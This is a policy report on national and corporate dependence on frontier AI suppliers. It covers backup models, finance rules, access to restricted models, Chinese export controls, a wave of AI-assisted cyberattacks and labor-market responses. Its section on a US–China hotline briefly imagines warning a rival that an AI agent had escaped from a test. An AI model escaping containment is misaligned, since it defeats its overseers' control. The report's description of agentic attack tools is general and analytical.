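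A company can best test a backup by turning off the main system on an ordinary day and measuring how long the switch takes and how many tasks are still done correctly. Greenberg Traurig notes that data rules, promises to customers and industry regulations may require checks before a company sends its work to a different model. A company that does these checks during a drill will not have to do them in an emergency. It could also hold an occasional drill without AI to test whether its staff can still do the work and to give them practice.

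### Rules for finance's critical suppliers

Financial regulators have done more than most other regulators to treat dependence on technology suppliers as a danger to the public. A bank can prepare for its own supplier's failure, but it has little reason to care that its competitors all chose the same supplier. If hundreds of banks lose the same service at once, payments could stop across a country.

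The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology services that support their important functions, to include a transition period in their contracts for these services, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. DORA also lets European regulators designate a supplier as critical, based on how many financial firms rely on it, what they use it for and how easily they could replace it. Regulators can then inspect the supplier, demand information and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the supplier, though that would cause the kind of interruption the law is meant to prevent.

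The regulators published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025, naming 19. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Of the three leading AI developers, only Google was listed, and only as a cloud company. The list still covers some use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because many banks buy access to them through those clouds.

The UK has had similar rules since January 2025, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical. A year later it had not named any, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

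A rival's AI model may be able to replace a bank's usual one during an outage, but it may not protect the bank against a mistake that both models make. The research on shared errors therefore weakens one reason regulators might hesitate to designate an AI developer as critical, which is that several companies sell comparable models and a bank could in principle switch. Designation would help regulators find out which banks relied on Fable and whether their backups worked, but it would not have let European regulators overrule the American order that took Fable offline.

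### The case for relying on the best system

Using several suppliers has a drawback if one system is much better than the others. During the shutdown, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", Bloomberg Government reported. In *A Mythos moment?*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz considers it essential that institutions quickly adopt frontier models to find and fix flaws in their software. A bank that used a weaker model to avoid depending on one supplier might miss a flaw that an attacker finds.

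The best model can be far ahead of others on difficult work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Fable's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. In November, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. In the Colombian law study, a vote among 15 models gave worse answers than the best model alone.

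However, a customer can keep a second supplier without giving it half the work. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a serious disease. The best system misses 5 percent of them, a second system misses 15 percent, and doctors working alone miss 30 percent. The hospital would miss 50 cases a year if it used the best system for everyone, and 100 if it split patients evenly between the two systems. It would do much better to use the best system and keep the second in reserve. During a 19-day shutdown, about 52 of these patients would arrive. Doctors alone would miss about 16 and the second system about 8, so the reserve would prevent about eight missed diagnoses without making anyone's care worse the rest of the year. The hospital could test the second system on old scans, at no risk to patients.

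A reserve does not protect against shared errors, because every hospital would still use the same system on ordinary days. If that system consistently missed one rare tumor, every hospital would miss it. To prevent this, some hospitals would have to use a different system all the time, and their patients would get worse care if it was less accurate. With the numbers above, each hospital that switched would miss another 100 cases a year, which is far too many to accept for protection against a flaw that might not exist. If the second system missed 6 percent instead of 15, each hospital would miss only 10 more cases a year, and a health authority might reasonably accept that. The authority would also need evidence that the two systems miss different tumors, since otherwise those patients would get worse care with no added protection.

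## Countries that depend on a foreign developer

A second AI system can protect a hospital when its main supplier fails, but less so if one foreign government has power over both suppliers. The three companies closest to AGI are all American. In June 2026 the US government restricted only Anthropic's models, so foreign customers could still buy from OpenAI or Google. But it could have restricted those companies' models in the same way.

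### Why this is not like importing oil

Customers can't stockpile hosted access to a model the way an oil importer can store months of supply. Unlike an imported machine, the model can also stop working for them when relations sour. The June order took effect within hours, and foreign customers had no reserve to draw on.

The next order could be easier for Washington to issue. In June, Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, but it has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If Anthropic can check nationality, officials could cut off only foreign users and hear far fewer complaints from American businesses.

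A weaker model may also mean weaker cyber defense, as The Economist argued in June in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *AI has granted America vast new powers*. If an attacker has version 5 of a model and the defender has version 4, the attacker can break in through a single flaw that only version 5 finds. Suppose a network has ten flaws that the attacker's model can find, and the defender's model has an 85 percent chance of finding each one. The defender then has an 80 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If the chance of finding each flaw drops to 65 percent, the chance of missing at least one rises to almost 99 percent.

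This argument assumes that the attacker has the better model. When Washington withholds a model from everyone abroad, it also withholds it from most foreign criminals. An ally faces the most danger later, if rivals have matched the model while the ally is still waiting for permission to use it.

### Who got the restricted models

Britain's AI Security Institute was the only organization outside the United States among the first users of Mythos Preview, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). But the institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on September 1. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift". OpenAI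 had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra just before releasing it.

Some officials in London suspected that Washington was behind Anthropic's decision. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American testers had examined them. By October 11 the White House had reversed its block on British testing, according to The Telegraph, as cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

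The EU negotiated with Anthropic for five months before getting access to Mythos 5. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but the two sides still had to agree on its type and scope, and on what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The June order complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 but would not get Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

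The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on a visit that ended on May 13, promised Japan that its government and financial institutions would have Mythos within two weeks. Japan announced on June 3, three weeks after the visit, that its government and some banks had access, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. The US order came nine days later. It stopped Japan from moving to Mythos 5 but did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

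India waited longest for access to Mythos. The first partners included no Indian company, so in April India asked Washington and Anthropic for "equitable" access, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos*. A few Indian organizations had Mythos Preview by early June, though Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) does not name them. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response agency, still lacked it in July and was using substitutes with about 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capability, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). By November CERT-In had Mythos, and Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी* put the other models it was testing at 80 to 85 percent of Mythos's capability.

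CERT-In still runs only small experiments with Mythos. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that officials do not want to send large amounts of sensitive data to a model on other companies' servers. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive hacking. There is no evidence that Anthropic passes customers' data to the agency. But a country that scans its power grid with Mythos reveals the grid's weak points to a company that reportedly works with another state's hackers and keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default.

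Being an ally therefore helped these governments but did not guarantee them access. They also had to persuade both a company and Washington, because the US government now helps choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) argues that this makes access less certain and gives other countries more reason to seek their own AI.

### How they reacted to the June order

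The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

An editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint argued that frontier AI costs too much for the country to pursue. It recommended "strategic autonomy", meaning that no decision made abroad should be able to disable the AI used in healthcare, education, government and defense. This is a more useful goal than general independence, because a government can list those systems and test what happens when each one loses access to its model.

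American companies have their own reasons to oppose a lasting ban. Anthropic says 80 percent of its consumer use is outside the United States, and many of its staff are foreign. These interests probably helped keep the June order short-lived, but they did not prevent it.

### Nuclear weapons, encryption and the F-22

The Economist compares the June order with three earlier cases in which the United States kept technology from other countries, including its allies. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons program after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, after Britain had developed technology of its own. The British case seems to support building a national AI model, since there is little reason to withhold technology from an ally that already has it. But Britain's nuclear knowledge stayed useful for decades, whereas a model that matches the frontier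 in spring may be well behind by autumn. A copied file of model weights is also much easier to hide than the uranium and plutonium that inspectors measure to enforce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The United States also blocked exports of modern encryption after it emerged in the 1970s, but the methods eventually became public. Open-weight models could undermine AI controls in the same way. However, AI controls are harder to escape than encryption controls were, because a frontier model needs scarce chips even after someone has obtained the weights, while an encryption method fits in a short paper and runs on an ordinary computer. AI controls are also more harmful to allies, because a sound encryption method protects its user even when another country has a better one, but a second-best tool for finding flaws may not.

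America kept the F-22 fighter for itself and sold allies the F-35. The Economist expects a similar hierarchy for AI, in which America keeps the best capabilities, allies get the next best, and everyone else buys a restricted version. ENISA was in much this position in September, when it had Mythos 5 but not 5.1. But an ally holds its own F-35s and could fly them for a while after a dispute, whereas ENISA's access could end the same day. America could also keep the F-22 exclusive for many years because nobody could quickly build an equal, while leads in AI have lasted months. The F-22 is the best comparison for 2026, but encryption may be a better one for later years if open-weight models keep up.

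### China's draft export controls

Chinese open-weight models are the most obvious alternative for a country worried about depending on the United States. During the June shutdown, the startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. But China may restrict access to its best models too. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, partly because they were concerned about American models like Mythos (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

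On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that developers would need a license to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
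- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third threshold is vague enough to cover many more models, because the draft does not specify a ranking body and includes measures as different as safety and worldwide usage.

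China's draft and the American order restrict almost opposite things. In June the US Commerce Department treated an answer sent over the internet as an export. China's draft would control transfers of the technology itself, but not apps, websites or other online services. It would also exempt technology that is already public, so a company that has downloaded Kimi K3's weights could keep running them.

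Access to future models is less certain. The Commerce Ministry has suggested granting licenses automatically for open-source technology, but developers would still need them. Developers must already register exports of the listed technologies while the government decides on final rules. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In early December, HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is letting open models reach other countries while making clear that it can stop them, which fits the evidence so far.

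A column in Business Standard discusses whether security or economic nationalism explains the restrictions in both countries. According to the column, most past trade limits justified by security were really protectionism. But China had been using cheap models to extend its economic power, so reversing that policy would suggest that its security fears are genuine. The October draft, which came later, weakens that inference because its exemption for online services lets Chinese companies keep selling abroad. ChinaTalk also considers the draft's rules on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

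### What a country can do

A country has five main ways to reduce its dependence. The costs and delays below are rough comparisons because they depend heavily on the country's size.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National or European frontier model | Very high, and again for each new generation | Years | A cutoff by any foreign government | May trail models that are free to download |
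| Open-weight model run at home | Moderate, for chips, power and staff | Weeks if the chips are in place | Loss of hosted access, exposure of data | Months behind the frontier |
| Treaty that guarantees access | Little money, but concessions elsewhere | Months or years | Sudden or discriminatory cutoffs | The supplier's government may break it in an emergency |
| Foreign model on domestic hardware | High, partly recovered through sales of computing time | Often years for a new data center | Exposure of data, failed connections abroad | The developer still controls the weights |
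| Bargaining with chip equipment | Low as a threat, high if carried out | Slow to hurt the other side | Deliberate political pressure | Damages the country's own exporters |

A European project to build a frontier model would start far behind. The Economist estimates that America has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. If the project had a fifteenth of the leader's training computation, the growth rates used earlier to estimate leads imply a delay of about 12 or 13 months, assuming equally good algorithms and equally fast growth in computing power. The best open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind in hacking in the spring, so Europe could spend enormous sums on a model weaker than one it could download. France's Mistral, the leading European developer, has lost ground, according to the Business Standard column. The strongest reason for such a project is that Chinese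 developers might stop publishing their weights.

More computing power would help with several of these options, but Europe is struggling to add it. In Britain, requests for new grid connections roughly tripled in seven months and reached 125 gigawatts by June 2025, more than double the country's peak power demand, according to The Economist. OpenAI paused a data-center project there in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs. The Economist recommends more energy, easier planning and looser rules for developers, and warns governments against trying to steer investment.

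Europe has some bargaining power because America needs Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. But factories that already have these machines could keep running for months after an embargo began, while access to a model can end within hours. An embargo would also hurt the Dutch manufacturer and the Taiwanese factories that supply Europe. The machines are therefore more useful for negotiating terms in advance than for retaliating after losing access to a model.

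One realistic goal for such negotiations is a notice period before a country loses access. The US government would probably insist on an emergency exception to any guarantee of access, and it would have used that exception in June. A promise of 30 days' notice in other cases would be easier to keep and would give hospitals and banks time to switch. For most countries, the best value is probably such an agreement plus an open-weight model for essential services, run domestically and tested in advance. Neither would give a country's cyber defenders the best tools, so the country would still have to negotiate for access to restricted models.

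### A data center without the weights

Hosting a foreign developer's model locally would probably leave a country dependent on that developer, although governments often describe domestic data centers as a route to AI sovereignty. If a country built a data center with its own chips and persuaded an American developer to run its best model there, sensitive data could stay in the country, which would answer much of CERT-In's concern. But the developer would probably encrypt the model's weights and keep the key, so it could still switch the model off.

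India already has a weaker form of this arrangement. Anthropic serves Claude from computing capacity it rents in Amazon's Indian data centers, as Lakshmi T explains. But Anthropic applied the June shutdown everywhere, so a server in India would not have kept Fable running.

Owning the hardware can make the country's legal position worse. Commerce has a stronger legal claim over weights than over use through the internet, so Washington could more easily defend blocking a shipment of weights to a foreign data center than blocking hosted access. Similarly, under China's draft, online use would need no license, but running a covered model on computers abroad would. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that automatic licenses may be available if the Chinese provider owns those computers. A country that insisted on owning them might therefore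 lose access to automatic licensing.

After a cutoff, the country would still have its chips, power supply and trained staff, and it could load an open-weight model onto the same machines. The developer would lose computing capacity that is hard to replace, so it has a reason to argue against a cutoff. The sovereignty argument is therefore sound for the data and the backup model, but not for the frontier model. A government that pays for such a center should have an open-weight substitute working there before it moves any essential service onto the foreign model.

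## Policy for rapid disruption of work and security

A backup model helps a country that loses access to a foreign system, but it helps much less when AI remains available and changes the country faster than its institutions can respond. In the autumn of 2026, criminals using AI attacked so many organizations that some security firms turned victims away. Changes in employment have been far smaller, but some developers, legislators and economists want governments to prepare for larger ones.

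Disruption is rapid when it happens faster than the institutions that normally deal with it can respond, such as courts, colleges, benefit offices and software maintainers. A change that takes a few months can do more damage than a larger one spread over a generation.

### How the speeds compare

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| From choosing a target to privileged access, in some Canadian incidents | Under 3 hours |
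| Average gap between Anthropic's versions of Mythos in 2026 | 72 days |
| Doubling of AI hacking ability, by a spring 2026 estimate | About 4 months |
| Repair of half of reported open-source flaws, at 3.3 percent a month | About 21 months |
| A two-year retraining course | 24 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |

*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports the Canadian figure. The doubling time comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had earlier measured it at eight months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. At Anthropic's 2026 release pace, about ten model versions would come out while a worker completed a two-year course.

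Legislatures can move faster in an emergency, but the laws they pass are less precise. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress passed the CARES Act within weeks. It gave unemployed people a flat extra $600 a week, partly because old state computer systems could not easily calculate individual amounts. Most eligible workers received more in benefits than they had earned in their jobs.

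Some of the disruption may be temporary. RUSI, a British defense think tank, points out that tools such as Metasploit raised similar worries in the 2000s by automating parts of hacking, and that such tools often do the most damage before defenders adapt. That pattern is a reason to plan for a dangerous transition, whether or not the danger is permanent.

### The attacks since September

Most of the recent warnings concern "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out successive stages of a cyberattack with little human help. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands, try them and learn from the failures. Security professionals originally built such tools to test defenses. The best known is Artex.

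Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were searching faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly for old kinds of weakness, such as a forgotten password key, and the agency found no new kinds. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reached the same view in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), after responding to "numerous" incidents at government agencies and critical infrastructure. One possible exception is an Amazon report, cited by Greig, that hackers allegedly used a similar tool to discover an unknown flaw while breaking into Asian universities.

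Japan has some of the clearest numbers, because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble*, an article on the site Nippon.com, gives the regulator's count:

| Period | Reported breaches |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 |
| Each month, April to June 2026 | Under 200 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 |
| April 1 to October 16, 2026 | 2,094 |

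The regulator received about 52 breach reports a day in October, at least seven times the spring rate. But one attack can produce many reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes an attack on a single Japanese cloud provider that disabled services for 495 clients. The regulator's count also does not separate AI-assisted breaches from the rest, so it is better evidence of a surge than of what caused it.

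Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms in several countries, and most reported many more breaches in October. Many put the increase at between 30 and 100 percent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. The Israeli company Sygnia rejected as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. These firms sell help with breaches, so they have some interest in alarming the public, but a firm gains little by turning customers away. Kobie (2026) notes in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that not every firm agrees the industry is struggling to keep up.

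On December 5 the FBI warned that hacking campaigns with limited human involvement had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hackers had recently breached systems including the FBI's own database of warrants and background checks, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

Older British figures don't help measure the trend. In April the NCSC's chief said the agency was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That is over 200 a year, but IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives only 80 for the year to August, so the two figures probably measure different things.

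There is strong evidence that attacks have risen sharply, and good evidence that AI caused much of the rise. But the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and the current attack tools are noisy enough to detect easily, so the evidence does not show that defense has become hopeless.

These attacks also show a limit of restricted access. Withholding Mythos did nothing to stop people from using weaker systems against unprotected networks. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

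### What has happened to jobs

Global call-center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026). The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, which suggests but does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of those who left call-center work found other service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry association nevertheless says that its contact-center and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

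A fall of 5.3 percent over almost three years averages less than 2 percent a year. Retirement and ordinary turnover can absorb much of that, so it is hard to call this rapid disruption yet.

Programmers use AI more heavily than most workers, but the studies of their output measure how much they produce, not how many are employed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the company did not reverse a larger share of them. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the gain therefore does not reach users, which may be one reason employment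 changes more slowly than the tools do.

The most worrying job data concern young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. After accounting for company-wide shocks, it finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. This is consistent with employers keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

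*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Using chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, also found no discernible disruption across the American labor market.

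These findings are compatible, because an average across all workers can hide a fall in hiring among one age group. But all three studies predate the near-AGI systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what those systems will do.

### Sharing flaws and reporting attacks

When several companies scan the same program with AI, its maintainers can receive several reports of the same flaw. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to prevent this. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans what, confirms that flaws are real, and decides which repairs come first.

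The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported at the time that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and prioritizing patches, but this doesn't show how many flaws have been repaired.

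Gold Eagle will probably help more with duplicates than with the shortage of people. SecurityWeek notes that it uses existing federal powers and resources. Thousands of open-source flaws are waiting for someone to check them or write a patch, and sorting them better won't add people to do that work. A shared list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to hackers, and the Treasury itself disclosed a breach this autumn, though there is no evidence that it reached Gold Eagle.

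According to Constantin, the administration also uses the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to decide who gets access to new models. If so, a company might hesitate to report an embarrassing flaw to it, because the same officials could decide whether the company gets the best tools.

Faster repair can also cause outages. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes outages in November that affected banks and American air traffic control to rushed updates. A clearinghouse that pushes for speed should therefore also fund testing.

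Incident reporting helps officials notice when many separate attacks belong to one campaign. The FBI announced a six-step program called Countershift on December 1, partly to streamline reporting (Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Because speed matters more than completeness at first, a company under attack could send a short notice within hours and a full account later, which would also leave more time for repairs.

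Britain wants to automate more of its cyber defense with AI agents that find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But the NCSC's David Chismon warns that autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on and expects AI to favor attackers in the short term.

### A hotline and plans for a crisis

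The case for a US–China hotline on AI is that one government could mistake the source or purpose of an attack. In December, American officials increasingly suspected that hackers affiliated with China had used Artex against US agencies, and China rejected the accusation. Officials could use the hotline to ask about an intrusion before retaliating, or to warn that an AI agent had escaped from a test. It would be modeled on the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

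A hotline cannot ensure that either side answers or tells the truth. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary. Officials also cannot warn a rival about an escaped AI agent if the developer has not told them, so a hotline depends on domestic incident reporting.

European plans have focused on resilience. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on July 7, prioritizes safe use of advanced AI, stronger cybersecurity and more European AI for defense, according to European Outdoor Group's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. CFG, a think tank, recommends a high-security data center under European control and wants work to start now because building one takes years.

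*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* followed in September. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), which describes a workshop held that month, presents the strategy as a response to a scenario in which AI sidelines Europe economically and geopolitically within a few years. The workshop was about how Europe could preserve its competitiveness, security and sovereignty. A crisis plan has to turn such broad aims into practical tests, such as how long a hospital can treat patients after an attack takes its records offline. Europe would also need a reserve of people, since October showed that private responders can run out.

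### Unemployment insurance with a trigger

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time. An automatic trigger increases or extends payments once a published statistic crosses a threshold, without a new vote. The United States has one in its Extended Benefits program, which usually adds 13 weeks in a state where the share of covered workers collecting benefits reaches 5 percent and is well above its recent level. That threshold is high, and Congress has repeatedly passed temporary extensions in recessions.

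The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a more sensitive trigger in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019). The government would send people money when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

A national trigger may miss a shock from AI. Suppose a region has 10 million workers, of whom 200,000 work in customer service. AI eliminates 20 percent of the customer-service jobs in a year, and none of the 40,000 people who lose them finds other work. The unemployment rate rises by 0.4 points (40,000 ÷ 10 million), so Sahm's trigger does not fire.

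Suppose the region also offers 26 extra weeks of benefits to anyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment has fallen by 5 percent within twelve months. The rule takes effect after the first 10,000 losses. At $500 a week, the extra benefits for 40,000 people cost at most $520 million (40,000 × 26 × $500).

A false alarm would cost much less, because only unemployed people can collect benefits. For example, the statistics office might reclassify some jobs, making employment appear to fall when it hasn't. If 6,000 people are out of work for ordinary reasons and each draws 13 extra weeks of benefits on average, the mistake would cost $39 million.

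Longer unemployment benefits keep some people out of work longer. In a study of American benefit rules, Katz and Meyer (1990) estimated that each additional week of eligibility lengthens the average spell of unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. By that estimate, 26 more weeks of eligibility would add four or five weeks to the average spell. The extra time may be worthwhile if people use it to find work that suits them, but not if their old occupation is gone for good.

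### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at a lower wage. Until 2022, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered it to some workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It covered half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. Someone who went from $55,000 to $43,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

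*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the program's age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The study concluded that the program paid for itself, because people who work pay taxes and draw fewer benefits. This is unusually good evidence for a labor policy. Wage insurance would help the call-center workers who found other jobs at lower pay, but not someone who cannot find a job at all. The program was small, so its results may not hold if millions of people compete for the same openings.

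The record of retraining is mixed. Hyman (2018) found in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that workers accepted into Trade Adjustment Assistance earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were turned down, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year. Programs that work with employers to train people for a particular industry do better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, found earnings gains of 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. These programs screen applicants carefully, so they may be hard to expand to everyone who needs help.

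Retraining also requires somebody to guess which jobs will last. Short courses with an employer committed to hiring reduce the risk of a wrong guess, since the job exists when the course begins. Two years of training for work that a later model can do might leave a worker worse off than two years of wage insurance.

### Taxes on AI and capital

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios in 2025, under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government to redistribute. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI that year, including about $12.5 billion on access to models. A 3 percent tax on that access would have raised about $375 million, less than the $520 million that the customer-service example could cost and far too little for a national shock. The tax's main attraction is that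 its revenue would grow with AI use.

A token tax would also fall on a hospital that uses AI to find tumors and a bank that uses it to repair software. Companies could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own machines, so it might push them towards systems that nobody monitors.

Taxing capital and labor more evenly may be a better approach. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that after the 2017 tax changes, the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at about 5 percent. A company can therefore save money by automating a job even when the machine is no more productive than the worker. Raising taxes on capital to narrow the gap would reduce this incentive without requiring officials to decide what counts as AI. It would also make useful investment more expensive, and companies might move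 some of it abroad.

### Dividends from a public fund

A public fund could own shares and pay every adult part of the returns. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed one in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. Altman estimated payments of about $13,500 a year per adult within a decade, assuming the value of companies and land doubled.

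Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would immediately give the public half of the large AI companies, through a fund his office values at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each of the roughly 270 million American adults would get about $1,040 a year. Altman's larger figure depends on rapid growth and on taxing the whole economy, so neither proposal could replace most people's wages soon.

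Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Jones and Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work increased. This result is reassuring about small payments but provides little evidence about the effects of large ones.

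A dividend reaches people whom other programs miss, including graduates who have never had a job, but it spreads the money thinly. In the customer-service example, a dividend of $1,040 a year equals about two weeks of benefits for someone who has lost a job, and most of the fund's money would go to people who have not lost one. A dividend makes more sense as a way to share lasting profits than as an emergency response.

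### Preparing for a shock the data do not show

Skeptics can point to the Danish results, the growth in the Philippines and the slow decline in call centers, and argue that governments should wait for a problem to appear before paying to solve it. Developers also have an incentive to describe their products as powerful enough to transform the economy.

The argument for acting early is that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Japan's breach reports went from under 200 a month to 830 in 16 days, and no legislature could have written a program in that time. People can debate the terms of an automatic rule calmly in advance, and the rule has little cost or effect unless a shock triggers it.

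Rules can trigger when they shouldn't, though. In July 2024 the American unemployment rate crossed Sahm's threshold, but no recession followed. Sahm had warned that an influx of new workers might be distorting the signal. Under her 2019 plan, the government would have sent money to households across the country while the economy was growing.

A rule might also address the wrong problem. The strongest evidence of harm concerns young people whom employers are not hiring, many of whom could not collect unemployment insurance because they have not worked long enough. A government that relied only on an occupational trigger set up in 2026 would have missed the one group already affected. Governments could reduce this risk by tracking hiring as well as layoffs and by making each rule expire unless the legislature renews it.

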